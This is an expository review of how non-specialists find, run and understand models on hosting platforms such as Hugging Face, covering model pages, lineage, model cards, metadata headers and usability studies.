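# Model-Hosting Platforms for Non-Specialists: Usability, Documentation and Responsible Reuse

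## What does a model's page on a hosting platform contain?

A model-hosting platform is a website where people store, describe, search for and download trained AI models. The dominant one is Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name, and most research on how people document and reuse models draws on it. Anyone can open an account and upload a model, and anyone can download most of the models there, usually for free. In August 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA moved to buy the company; 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face，开源社区终究逃不过委身巨头的宿命？*, an article in the Chinese business press, gave the price as $12.9 billion.

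Every model on the platform has its own page. Machine-learning engineers write most of these pages, largely for one another. But many people who want to use a model are non-specialists, meaning that they use models at work or in private life without training in machine learning. Many non-specialists cannot program.

### The file and its copies

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts with more or less random numbers and adjusts them, using a very large set of examples, until the model's output is close enough to what the developer wants. Nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading the file. Running the model requires software that combines an input with the weights in the right order, so a download usually includes a small configuration file describing the model's structure and, for a language model, a table for splitting text into the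 short pieces the model processes.

The space a model's weights take up depends on how many there are and how many bits each one uses. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 28 billion weights. At 16 bits each, a common precision, they take up about 56 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take up about 14, which a well-equipped home computer can hold, but the model loses some accuracy.

Few organisations can pay to train a large model from scratch, so many uploaded models are built from someone else's. The earlier model is called the base model and the new one a derived model. Its maker may have trained the base model further on a narrower set of examples (fine-tuning), rounded its weights to fewer bits (quantization) or blended the weights of several models into one (merging). A model may go through several of these steps. One model popular in late October 2026 has a name of fifteen parts joined by hyphens,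 which starts with "Qwen3.8-27B", has "Heretic-Uncensored" in the middle and ends in "GGUF". A newcomer can learn very little from this name, but an experienced reader can tell that the model began as Alibaba's, that someone has since modified it to stop refusing certain requests ("Uncensored"), and that the file is in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers.

A model's lineage is the chain of base models and datasets it was built from. Lineage matters because test results describe only the model that was tested. If Alibaba tests Qwen3.8-27B on medical questions, the results are weak evidence about a copy that a stranger has retrained and compressed. The record of a model's lineage is also usually incomplete, because developers seldom publish the data they trained the first model on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and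 found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

Visitors often download a copy of a model instead of the original. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's list of trending models, *Models*, showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and 1.38 million for a compressed version uploaded by a research group at an Austrian institute. For a smaller model, Spark-X2.6-4B, it showed 8,220 for the original and 147,000 for the GGUF copy. This is presumably because the copies fit on machines people own. The page a visitor reads may therefore be the work of someone who had no part in building or testing the original. A "Base only" switch above the list hides the derived models, but it helps only visitors who know what the phrase means.

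These copies explain a large part of the platform's growth. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the records of every model on 8 August 2025 and got 1,922,385. By late October 2026, the site's own counter showed 3,192,960, two thirds more. Much of that increase came in the first seven months of 2026, when the total rose from 2.43 to 2.96 million, roughly 2,500 models a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of Hugging Face's summer report. People have made more than 170,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's fall survey. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, counted only active language models, leaving out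 those for images, sound and other data, and found 505,277 from 90,351 contributors on 29 December 2025.

Hardly anyone uses most of these models. 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% of them have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Of the 1.9 million models that Jewitt and colleagues collected, 148,729 (under 8%) had received a "like". The total number of models therefore overstates the choice a visitor has.

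### One page, part by part

Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight language model (one whose weights anybody can download), on 1 December 2026. Its announcement (Amazon, 2026) recommended the model to software engineers, researchers, educators, analysts and legal teams, who might have it check documents against a policy. The model's page, Amazon's *Ergo*, follows the platform's standard layout. Ergo is unusually large. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Pages for small models have the same parts.

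The model's name, Amazon-FMR/Ergo, is at the top of the page. The part before the slash is the account that uploaded the model (FMR is Amazon's Frontier Model Research group), and the part after it is the model. For a visitor who cannot program, checking the account name is the quickest way to tell a developer's own page from a copy. Counters for likes and followers appear next to the name. An early copy of the page shows 22 likes and a slightly later one shows 1.4 thousand, so the number measures attention and has little to do with quality.

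Then comes a row of small labels. "Text Generation" is the task, "English" the language and "coding" a speciality, and anyone can read those. Clicking on one brings up the list of all models with the same label, which is a way to search without typing anything. The others are for engineers:

- "Transformers" is the software library that loads the model.
- "Safetensors" is a file format that holds weights and no executable code, so that opening the file cannot start a hidden program.
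- "Mixture of Experts" describes a design in which only a fraction of the weights works on each piece of text.
- "mxfp4" and "8-bit precision" concern how the file stores the numbers.

The page's summary gives a misleading size of 598 billion parameters. Press coverage such as Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) puts the model at 1.1 trillion. The compressed file probably packs two 4-bit weights into each 8-bit slot, so a program that counts slots would find about 550 billion, plus the parts that Amazon left unpacked. The list of trending models shows a similar discrepancy, with 763 billion parameters for DeepSeek's model and 197 billion for the Austrian group's copy. An engineer would recognise the pattern, but a non-specialist would take the number at face value, and would in any case have more use for the download size. TrustList's *Ergo*, a software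 directory entry, gives this as 626 gigabytes for the most compressed version and 2.22 terabytes for the fullest, far beyond any ordinary computer. A visitor to the Hugging Face page can work out the download size from the file sizes.

The licence, "amazon-ergo-open-weight-license", is listed under the labels. A visitor could find a plain-language summary of a standard licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 in a minute, but this name shows only that Amazon wrote its own terms. To find out whether a small firm may build a product on Ergo, a visitor has to open the full text, *LICENSE.md*, among the files. Opening it takes one click and no technical skill, but understanding it is harder.

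Three tabs divide the rest of the page. "Model card" opens first and holds the descriptive text, where a person who cannot program will get most of their information about the model. "Files and versions" holds the weights, the configuration and the licence, with a record of every change. Anybody can click to download a file, though double-clicking the weights does nothing. A user who notes the date or version can later check the record of changes to see whether the model behind a piece of work is still the one on the page. "Community" is a public discussion board. It had 17 entries on the later copy of the Ergo page, and it may be the only place where a non-specialist can ask a question in plain language.

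The last part of the page is a "Use this model" button, which opens a panel of instructions. The first instructions are a few lines of Python, a programming language, that fetch the model and ask it "Who are you?" A longer version spells out the steps. It begins with an installation command behind a hash mark, which makes Python skip the line. An engineer knows to run that command separately, but a beginner who pastes the whole block into Python installs nothing and gets an error. The panel then links to Google Colab and Kaggle, online notebook services that let people run code in a browser, and gives commands for vLLM, a program for serving models to many users from a powerful machine. Even a capable programmer would need a lot of hardware. According to the TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot, it was unclear how easy Ergo would be to run at first, because Amazon had tuned it for its own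 chips.

The panel on the later copy of the page adds a link to HuggingChat, the platform's chat site, where a visitor can type a question to Ergo and read the answer. For someone who cannot program, this is the only entry in the panel that leads to a working model.

### The model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Mitchell, Wu, Zaldivar and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that every released model come with a model card, a document of one or two pages. Developers at the time often released a model with one overall accuracy figure, which can hide that the model works well for one group of people and badly for another. A model card would list the uses the developers intended and give separate test results for each relevant group, such as by age, sex or skin type, and for combinations of these. The paper compares model cards to the data sheets that manufacturers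 supply with electronic components, and includes examples for a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of abusive online comments.

Their card has nine sections:

- *Model details*: who built the model, when, which version it is, and under what licence.
- *Intended use*: the uses and users the developers planned for, and uses that are out of scope.
- *Factors*: the groups, instruments and conditions that might affect performance, such as lighting for a camera.
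- *Metrics*: how the developers measured performance, and why they chose that measure.
- *Evaluation data*: what they tested the model on.
- *Training data*: what they trained it on, as far as they can disclose it.
- *Quantitative analyses*: the results, broken down by the factors.
- *Ethical considerations*: sensitive data, risks to people and possible harms.
- *Caveats and recommendations*: whatever a user should still know.

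Model cards were meant from the start for non-specialists as well as machine-learning practitioners and software developers. The intended readers included policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a system, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek redress. But at least half of a card's nine sections assume some knowledge of how engineers train and test models. The proposal consisted of a template and two examples, and did not include a trial with readers.

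Hugging Face took up the idea, and its documentation similarly says that model cards are meant to promote responsible use and inform users of each model's limitations and biases. On the platform, however, the card is a text file named README.md, the traditional name for the note in a software package that explains how to install and start it. The uploader can write anything there or nothing, and the nine sections are at most a suggestion. A card on Hugging Face therefore often serves two purposes, the 2019 one of explaining what a model is fit for and the older one of helping a fellow programmer get started, and the space tends to go to the second. Several research teams have measured how well developers fill in their cards.

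### The header that runs the labels

At the top of the same text file, out of sight for anyone reading the finished page, there is room for a block of metadata, meaning short fields in a fixed format that software can read. Here is one for an imaginary model that sorts ecologists' field notes by the species they mention:

```
---
license: apache-2.0
language: en
pipeline_tag: text-classification
library_name: transformers
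base_model: example-lab/small-english-model
datasets:
  - example-lab/field-notes
tags:
  - ecology
---
```

The rows of dashes mark where the block begins and ends. The `license` line produces the licence label on the page. A developer that uses its own licence terms, such as Amazon, enters "other" there and adds a name and a link. `language` gives the language of the text the model handles, here English, and `pipeline_tag` gives the model's task, using a term from the platform's fixed list. `library_name` gives the software that loads the model, which determines the code shown under "Use this model". `base_model` gives the model from which this one was derived, and `datasets` lists the data used to train this one. The lines under `tags` are keywords that the developer can choose freely.

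The platform turns such fields into linked labels on the Ergo page. "Text Generation" opens the general list filtered to that task, and "English" and "Transformers" do the same for language and library. Researchers also use these fields. To reconstruct lineages, Jewitt and colleagues followed the `base_model` entries from each model to its ancestors, then read the `datasets` entries along the chain.

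All this depends on what the uploader types. If the task is missing, a search by task will miss the model, however popular it is. Two of the thirty trending models in October 2026 had no task label, and one of those had 3.1 million downloads. A misspelt or partial dataset name doesn't lead to a dataset, and Jewitt and colleagues could match only 10,193 of the 12,514 dataset names they found to a dataset on the platform.

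The header and the text are also filled in separately, so a page can have one without the other. The page for jaxreissner's *Echo*, a small derived model, lists a task, a language, a dataset and a non-commercial licence label. A box headed "Model tree" names its base model, one of the Llama 4 family from the American company Meta. A notice that the file exists but is empty appears in place of the card. In search results this model looks as well documented as any other, and visitors have to open the page to find out that its maker has written nothing about what it is for.

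### The non-specialists, and what responsible reuse asks of them

Non-specialists come to these pages for different reasons. An ecologist may have forty thousand camera-trap photographs and no time to sort them. A clinician may want to summarise patient letters on a hospital computer because the letters must not leave the building. Other visitors include analysts with a spreadsheet of customer complaints, small firms that cannot afford a yearly subscription, and hobbyists who run image generators on a gaming computer. The ecologist very likely knows some programming from statistics and can follow a Python example with effort, but the clinician probably cannot.

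Some people use a model without ever seeing its page. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Someone else chose the model and decided whether it suited their crops.

Research on model reuse mostly studies people who write code, not non-specialists. For their survey of what users need, Ajibode and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for programs that load a model from Hugging Face and wrote to the people who made them. The 95 who answered are mainly application developers (42%) and people who build models into software (38%). This is a sensible way to find users, but it misses anyone who does not write code, as does every study that samples through GitHub. Results from such samples probably make the platform look easier to use than it is for non-specialists, since a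 page that confuses a working developer is unlikely to be clearer to a clinician.

Responsible reuse means using a model for purposes it was tested for, knowing its limits, keeping to its terms and passing that information on. A clinician who finds a model that summarises English text can check the model card to see whether the developers tested it on medical letters or only on news articles. She also needs to know its limits, for example whether it tends to drop negations, which might turn "no sign of infection" into an infection. The terms are in the licence and possibly in an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids and may rule out medical advice.

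The last condition applies when she hands the tool to a colleague, or when the hospital's technician compresses the model and uploads the smaller copy. If the new page has an empty card, the next user starts without anything she learned.

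## How far can a non-specialist get in finding and running a model?

Suppose the ecologist with the camera-trap photographs wants to know which ones show a badger. On a model-hosting platform, she has to search for a model, choose one from the results, get it running, and decide whether to trust its output. The design researcher Donald Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), called the distance between a person's goal and the actions a system demands the "gulf of execution". The gulf is narrow if she can drag her photographs onto a web page, but wide if she must first find compatible versions of a graphics driver and a software library.

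### Saying what is needed

Searching for a model on Hugging Face starts with choosing a task, and the tasks are labelled in engineers' terms. According to *PTMPicker* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2025), people with little AI training usually pick one of 44 task labels, sort the resulting models by downloads, likes or date, and read the model cards one at a time. The ecologist needs to know that "image classification" gives one label to a whole photograph, while "object detection" finds each animal and draws a box around it. A badger in the corner of a dark photograph may well call for a detector, but she has no particular reason to think of one.

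People often got stuck at this stage a few years ago, judging by questions on Hugging Face's own forum. Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community*, collected all 11,175 public discussions from the forum's opening in July 2020 to June 2023. They read a random sample until no new kind of difficulty appeared, which took 455 discussions, and sorted the difficulties into 17 categories. The largest was using and understanding models, with 106 of 737 mentions, nearly half of them from people who did not understand what a model was or did. Training came next (88), then memory and speed (80) and getting Hugging Face to work with other companies' software (67). Another 51 mentions concerned output that the user did not understand.

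The forum's beginner section had about 3,700 discussions, compared with 500 in the intermediate section. Beginners most often asked for a complete solution to a specific problem. For example, someone who wanted a system that answers questions with yes or no asked, "Is there any good model to do this?" Intermediate users asked for ready-made solutions about half as often and had more trouble training and converting models they had already found.

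Taraghi and colleagues could identify the cause of the problem in 72 discussions, where it was clear which answer had solved it. In 23 of these, the user did not know Hugging Face's libraries or programming interfaces well enough. In 12 the user lacked programming knowledge, and in 7 the user lacked knowledge of the theory. The platform was at fault in 24, because of missing features, missing documentation or bugs. Only about one question in six had an answer that the asker had clearly accepted, so this count probably leaves out the harder questions. Few of the people who had made the models were available to help, as only 2,299 of the 73,664 accounts that had uploaded a model were active on the forum.

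These findings are dated. The model people discussed most was BERT, a language model from 2018, and for most of the period a beginner could not ask a chatbot instead. But the 44 labels are still engineering terms, and choosing among them still takes some knowledge of what each one means.

### Choosing one

Searching by task label can return thousands of models, and sorting them by downloads is a poor guide to quality. The ecologist has to move between each candidate's card, file list and licence to learn whether it suits her photographs, laptop and purpose.

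*PTMPicker* is an attempt to automate this reading. The user fills in a form with the function, licence and hardware they want. A language model has already extracted the same fields from the model cards, so the program can rank models by how closely their described function matches the request, then check the top ones against the other conditions. In a trial with 100 requests, 85 had a suitable model among the top ten. However, the requests came from a language model rather than from people who needed a model. The team had it alter descriptions of existing models, for instance by turning "text-to-image" into "image-to-text". The requests therefore already used the vocabulary of the cards, which is the part the ecologist finds hard. The program also cannot assess models whose cards are missing or empty, which ruled out more than half of the 543,949 models the team had collected.

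Some developers also require visitors to apply for access before downloading a model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, read 662 discussion threads from the pages of 38 much-discussed models. Half of the threads were about general language models and half about models that handle images, sound or video. Permission to download came up in 85 threads, more than any other topic. One person gave a name and the affiliation "independent researcher" and was refused without a reason. Another had waited three days for an answer that normally took two hours. Most of these threads concerned Meta's Llama models, which made up a third of the language models in the sample, so the ranking reflects Llama more than the platform. Still, hobbyists and one-person firms have no institution to name when they apply.

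### Running it: six levels of access

Calling a model from a program came up in 61 of those threads, and installing one on a computer or server came up in 60. Several people reported getting an error after copying the example code exactly from the model's page. One had downloaded every file and still could not load the model. The threads come only from people who got far enough to try, so they leave out anyone who gave up while searching for a model.

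*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to measure the gulf of execution, though it covers only one kind of model. A geospatial foundation model is a large model trained on satellite images of much of the Earth. For any patch of ground, it usually produces an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the images show there, rather than a finished map. An ecologist can then map forest or crops by training a small classifier on the embeddings with relatively few labelled examples.

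They took 89 such models, released between 2021 and 2025, from four published surveys. Two raters went through each model's paper, code, documentation and any interface between October 2025 and January 2026. Both rated the same 20 models to begin with and agreed on 93% of their judgements, then divided the rest between them. They rated seven things:

- how much expertise a basic task takes;
- which ways of working with the model the release supports;
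- what helps a user to check the output;
- where a user can turn when stuck;
- whether work built on the model will stay reproducible;
- how many languages the documentation is in;
- whether the model is of any use without a good internet connection.

For expertise they used a scale of six levels, from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the developer provides | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A paper and perhaps code, but no weights | 26 | RingMo-Lite |
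| 1 | Weights, with little guidance | 19 | DINO-MM |
| 2 | Weights and a file that sets up the software | 18 | SatMAE |
| 3 | A notebook or script that runs a whole example | 20 | Clay |
| 4 | A hosted service that the user's own program can query | 1 | MOSAIKS |
| 5 | A graphical interface | 5 | Prithvi |

Young and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary conservation scientist who wants embeddings for her study area. At level 0, she finds a paper and sometimes the code that trained the model. To use a level 0 model such as RingMo-Lite, she would have to assemble a training set, often terabytes of satellite images, and train the model herself. The raters did not assess the 26 models at this level any further because there was no trained model to use.

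A non-specialist can at least download the weights for DINO-MM, a model from 2022, but there is no list of the software she needs to run it. She has to find versions of PyTorch (the library that runs the model) and CUDA (the layer that lets it use a graphics card) that work together, then write code to load her own images and get results out. The documentation covers none of this because the developers released the model so that other researchers could repeat the experiments in their paper.

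SatMAE, also from 2022, comes with an environment file that lets a user rebuild the developers' software set-up with a single command, which removes the most frustrating part of installation. She still has to type commands, and to extract embeddings she must read the source code to find the function that produces them.

Clay, from 2024, has a documentation website, videos and a set of notebooks, which are documents that mix explanation with code the reader can run piece by piece. The reader can go from loading data to embeddings without writing a program from scratch. They still have to install Python and keep it working, which a scientist who has learned some programming can manage but an analyst used to mapping software probably cannot.

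MOSAIKS, from 2021, is the only model at level 4. Its developers host the output, so she doesn't need a powerful computer or any of the software above, but she has to write her own program to request the numbers.

At level 5 she can work by pointing and clicking. IBM and NASA offer Prithvi through demonstrations on Hugging Face, with tutorials and a discussion forum. Google has built AlphaEarth into its Earth Engine mapping platform, where she can view and export the embeddings. However, she can't inspect AlphaEarth or its training data, and she can use it only online and for as long as Google keeps the service going. Tessera has an interactive map and ready-made embeddings to download, and its code and weights are open. In the ratings, Tessera is one of the two best-supported models and the only one that allows every way of working considered. Anyone can check that the map and download page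 exist, but the comparison deserves some caution because Young and a co-author, Srinivasan Keshav, also helped build Tessera.

Of the 89 models, 45 require the scientist either to train the model or to build its software environment with little help, and only 6 let her start without handling the model at all. Help for people who get stuck is also scarce, and only 8 of the 63 models she could download or use had anything beyond a README file written for fellow engineers. Access may be improving. The average access level was 2.2 for models released in 2025, up from between 1.3 and 1.6 in the previous three years, though only about fifteen of the models were from 2025.

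Young and colleagues think the drop after level 3 is unnecessary, and they blame academic publishing, which rewards better benchmark scores and gives no credit for an interface. Free tools such as Gradio and Streamlit can wrap existing code in a simple web page, and Young and colleagues estimate that a team could often use them to take a model from level 2 to level 5 within days. The estimate is plausible, but they did not test it on any of the models, and a web page that processes one sample image does much less than a tool that processes images of a whole national park.

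The paper's counts are more reliable than its percentages, some of which use 87 or 61 as the total where others use 89 or 63. The raters disagreed most about whether a model belonged at level 2 or 3. More importantly, the levels reflect two informed people's judgments of difficulty, and nobody watched a scientist try to use any of the models. University groups release much of the work in this field, and models on Hugging Face that work with its standard library are often easier to start than DINO-MM, so the proportions are unlikely to hold for the platform as a whole.

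### What users wanted, and how they judge output

Young and colleagues surveyed 11 researchers at an international conservation monitoring centre. Four wanted a new model to be available inside a platform they already used, such as Earth Engine or the mapping program QGIS, and they all rated their programming at 4 out of 5 or lower. Three preferred ready-made embeddings as data files and rated their programming at 4 or 5. Two wanted the source code. With so few people this is only a hint, but it makes sense that the less someone programs, the more they would want a model inside software they already use.

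Running the model may not be the main obstacle. On a scale where 7 means a major barrier, the respondents gave their highest scores to downloading large datasets (4.7), navigating data portals (4.6) and finding the right dataset (4.3). When asked what would most hinder them in adapting a model, four named preparing their own data and one named the cost of computing. The badger ecologist would probably recognise this problem, since her photographs may be in three folder structures on two hard drives, and no interface to a model will organise them for her.

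After running a model, the user still has to interpret its output. Norman paired the gulf of execution with a "gulf of evaluation", the effort of working out what a system has done and whether it is what one wanted. One respondent had crossed the first gulf with Tessera but not yet the second, reporting having "easily and successfully generated representations (but now need to interpret!)".

Young and colleagues asked what would matter most for trusting a model's output in a publication or a policy recommendation. Of the ten who answered, five chose a clear display of where the model is confident and where it is uncertain. Three chose high accuracy on a standard benchmark, one chose agreement with their own knowledge of the field, and one chose an explanation of the model's reasoning. The one respondent able to train such a model from scratch also chose the display of uncertainty. A team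 with a week of fieldwork can use a map of uncertainty to decide which places to visit.

None of the 63 usable models came with working, documented code that gives an uncertainty value for each prediction or pixel. A model that could do this without documenting it did not count. However, 61 of the 63 came with the code and data to reproduce their benchmark results. The respondents rated top benchmark scores 6.0 out of 7 as a property of a good model, but most would check a result in other ways. Ten would compare it by eye with sharper images, nine would compare it with their own field data or local knowledge, and nine would ask whether the patterns made ecological sense.

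The ecologist can do much the same without the developer's help. She can pick three hundred photographs at random, label them herself, and count how often the model's labels match hers, separately for night and day. This takes an afternoon and a spreadsheet, and it is a better guide to how well the model works in her wood than any score on its page.

### Routes round the code

In the Hugging Face forum thread *Help for Non-programmers/non-coders*, a non-programmer asked how to begin. A respondent answered that even programmers often don't know where to start, and that someone who only wants to use a model can treat the platform as "a simple free storage space" and do the rest in a graphical program. Several such routes now exist, and they differ in how much of the model card and licence the user is likely to see.

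**In the browser.** Some model pages have a box where a visitor can try the model by typing a sentence or uploading a picture. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Widgets*, the box appears only if an outside company is running the model, and these companies decide which models to run. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers* puts the number of such models in the thousands, a tiny share of the platform's total. The service charges by use beyond a free allowance. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses a wider measure and finds that 5.96% of models were usable through Hugging Face's own services without the user hosting them. A badger classifier from a small university group is unlikely to be among these models.

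This route keeps the user closest to the documentation, since the box is on the same page as the card and the licence label. However, if no company runs the model, the uploader can display example outputs instead, and a visitor may mistake a hand-picked sample for a trial of the model. The box also sends whatever the visitor types to an outside company, so the clinician cannot use it for patient letters.

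Developers can also build a small web application to demonstrate a model, which Hugging Face hosts as a Space. A Space is often the easiest way to try a model, but it has its own page, so the model's card is at least one click away. The link between the two can also be missing. In a forum post titled *Fix*, a developer explains that his demonstration did not appear on the pages of the models it used because he had named them only in a settings file that the platform does not scan. A Space also has its own licence field, which may differ from the licence of the model behind it. The header of VHuggingClass's *VSpace* gives the licence as that of Llama 3.1, a language model, but the only model it lists detects objects in pictures. This is a single hobby project, so it does not show how common the problem is.

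Programs such as LM Studio, GPT4All and Ollama download language models and run them on the user's own computer, usually with a chat window. They are the obvious choice for the clinician because the text can stay on the machine. They are less useful to the ecologist because they are made for language models.

In *Beyond the Cloud* (2025), Peter Sandrini, who teaches translation studies at Innsbruck, asks whether freelance translators could use language models without breaking their confidentiality agreements. Using models from Hugging Face directly, he writes, takes knowledge of Python and several libraries. He instead ran three models in each of GPT4All, Ollama and Llamafile (which packs a chatbot into a single file) on an ordinary office computer with 32 gigabytes of memory and no separate graphics card. In early 2025 he completed 54 tests, from translating a restaurant's web page to extracting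 legal terms. He did not use the larger version of Llama 3 because it responded too slowly. He also left out LM Studio, and describes it as rather difficult to install. A determined translator can therefore run these models, though a scholar of translation technology is not a typical translator.

LM Studio has since become easier to reach from Hugging Face. After changing their account settings, visitors can open a model in it from the "Use this model" button, as Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio* explains. The program's search tool shows which models suit the user's computer, according to 9to5Mac's *LM Studio expands beyond chat with Bionic*, so people do not have to work this out from file sizes. One blogger, in *LM Studio Bionic*, still finds the list of models overwhelming for anyone who does not already know what to look for. This is one person's opinion rather than evidence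 from watching beginners use the program.

LM Studio's instructions, *Download an LLM*, tell users to search by keyword and then choose among compressed copies with names like "Q3_K_S". They explain that the Q stands for quantization and recommend a 4-bit copy or better. They don't mention reading the model card or the licence, though a separate LM Studio introduction notes that models come under different licences. Someone who follows the instructions can therefore go from a keyword to a working chat without opening the model's page.

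**Through an assistant.** A user can also have an AI assistant do the work. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025), 15 people with varied technical backgrounds built image and text classifiers, both by conventional programming and by describing what they wanted to a language model. Fourteen did as well or better with the language model, and nine reported finishing much faster. The gains were especially large for people with little machine learning experience. This is the best evidence that an assistant can help non-specialists get from a goal to a working model, though it comes from a small group working on standard tasks.

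Hugging Face now offers a command-line tool, a connector and a set of instructions that let AI assistants work with the platform on the user's behalf. JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, has gone further by choosing the model for the user. With one short command, its coding assistant Junie installs a compressed version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B that JetBrains has tuned for it. The user needs no knowledge of models, but does need a recent Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory. In July 2026 LM Studio (2026) launched Bionic, an assistant that works on the user's documents with open models, either on their own computer or in the cloud for heavier tasks. The company promises not to keep cloud users' data, but a clinician would still need to notice whether she was using a model on her computer or in the cloud.

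On this route, whether anyone reads the model card depends on the assistant or the company behind it. JetBrains presumably read the licence for Qwen before shipping it. An assistant asked to "find me something that sorts badgers" might read ten cards more thoroughly than a person would, or take the first model that loads. The trial with 15 people does not settle this, since its main results are about accuracy and speed.

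A catalogue built for one profession can describe models in that profession's own terms. The BioImage Model Zoo is a shared catalogue of models for microscope images, and biologists can run many of them inside image-analysis programs they already know. *A Tool for Automatically Cataloguing and Selecting Pre-Trained Models and Datasets* (González, Cerezo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar service for software engineers. The tool reads the cards and metadata of new models on Hugging Face every day and files the relevant ones under 147 software engineering tasks, such as predicting bugs, where Hugging Face itself would offer only "text generation". Users can filter by licence, and each entry has a link to the original page and a reason for its inclusion.

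The catalogue is built from model documentation, so it preserves more of it than the desktop route does. It also preserves the documentation's faults, because it ranks models by scores that developers reported on their own cards. The evidence from users is thin. Seven researchers and data scientists watched a demonstration in April 2025 and agreed that the tool was clear and easy to use, but the team has yet to run its planned experiment. The tool also serves software engineers, the profession that needs the least help. An equivalent for ecologists or clinicians would do more good, but someone who knows both the field and machine learning well would have to draw up the list of tasks.

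### Does easy access lead people to skip checks?

In the survey by Young and colleagues, a conservation researcher with more than ten years' experience feared that a polished path from data to decision would bypass checks with experts and the people affected "by virtue of its sheer ease and rapidity". Another respondent worried about people using AI output without validating it. If they are right, making models easier to run could make responsible reuse less likely.

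Young and colleagues did not test this, and their ratings address only half of it. The ratings show that the easier models offer hardly more help with checking results than the difficult ones. Clay, Prithvi and AlphaEarth, like DINO-MM, have reproducible benchmarks but no uncertainty estimates, explanations of results or tools for comparing output with conditions on the ground. Tessera and SatLas add only the comparison tool.

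Whether she would doubt it less is a question about behaviour. A difficult installation keeps out people who cannot program, and there is no reason to think they are worse at spotting an implausible forest. The checks the respondents favoured, such as looking at sharper images and comparing with field data, depend on knowing the place and can be done with any interface. But the respondents were professionals whose work gets reviewed, describing in a survey what they would do, and a consultant with a deadline might behave differently.

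The discussion threads that Liu, Yu and colleagues read, mostly from people taking the hard route, don't suggest that difficulty makes users careful. Of 662 threads, 5 dealt with what a licence allows and 2 with bias, compared with 121 mentions of getting a model to run. People may read a licence without posting about it, though. A proper test would randomly assign ecologists to do the same task in a notebook or a graphical interface, plant errors in the output, and count how many in each group find them.

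## Do non-specialists understand model cards?

Researchers have seldom given readers a real model card and watched them use it. The fullest test, *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT. It examined whether analysts without formal training in machine learning could use the cards on Hugging Face, and whether a card that readers can click on and type into would serve them better.

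### Twenty analysts and one card

They first showed ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics a standard card and a mock-up of an interactive one. All ten doubted that an untrained analyst would understand the standard card or know how to act on it. Six thought its language and layout suited engineers. Three added that even students of the subject struggle with terms such as "precision" and "recall".

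For the main study, 176 people filled in a questionnaire. The researchers excluded 89 who never used machine-learning models and 28 who had studied machine learning, statistics or computer science at university. From the remaining 59 they chose 20: ten who wrote code less than once a quarter or never, and ten who wrote it daily or weekly. In an hour-long interview, each analyst explored the card of a real model while thinking aloud about what they wanted to know and whether they could find it. A researcher then demonstrated a working interactive version, which the analyst also explored.

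The model labels an English sentence as positive or negative, a task called sentiment analysis, which the researchers picked because most people find it easy to grasp. Even so, eight of the 20 analysts could not say correctly what the model did after looking at the standard card. Four took it for a general text classifier and could not predict its output. Two thought the model and its base model both did sentiment analysis. One mistook the training dataset for the model, and one gave no answer. Another three answered correctly but were guessing, and the remaining nine were both right and reasonably sure.

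The result is worse than it looks, because the participants were not typical non-specialists. Eleven of the 20 rated their own skill in machine learning or data science as advanced or expert, and the group included a machine learning developer and a machine learning researcher who had evidently learned on the job. Crisan and colleagues saw no large difference between the analysts who coded often and those who did not. An office worker without that background would probably do no better. But all 20 read the same awkward card, so eight in 20 is not an estimate of how often people misread model cards in general.

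### Why they misread it

The model's name is distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english. DistilBERT is a compact language model, "uncased" means that it ignores capitalisation, and SST-2 is a collection of sentences from film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. The name does not contain the word "sentiment", so readers can work out the model's purpose from it only if they recognise SST-2. A government data scientist in the study asked whether SST-2 was a list of sentences, and who had written them.

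The analysts also did not find a plain statement of purpose where they expected one. One said, "The first thing I am looking for is an introduction to the model," but could not see it. Another expected to lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds. Four of the ten experts had already asked for a one-line summary, such as "this is a sentiment analysis model".

The information was also spread over two pages. DistilBERT is a smaller version of an earlier model, BERT, and someone then trained it further on the film reviews. The derived model's card describes only this further training. The rest is on the card for DistilBERT, the base model, which does not do sentiment analysis. An engineer follows the link and knows which facts about the base model also apply to the derived one. The two analysts who credited both models with the same ability had combined the cards wrongly.

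Technical terms caused the remaining problems, and the ones for test results matter most to someone choosing a model. Suppose a shop has 100 reviews, 50 of them positive, and a model marks 40 as positive and is right about 36 of them. Its precision is 36 out of 40, or 90%. Its recall is 36 out of the 50 positive reviews, or 72%. Its accuracy, the share of all reviews that it labels correctly, is 82%, because it also gets 46 of the 50 negative ones right. A shop that wants quotations for its website needs high precision, and one that wants to count its satisfied customers also needs high recall, but the standard card gave only accuracy.

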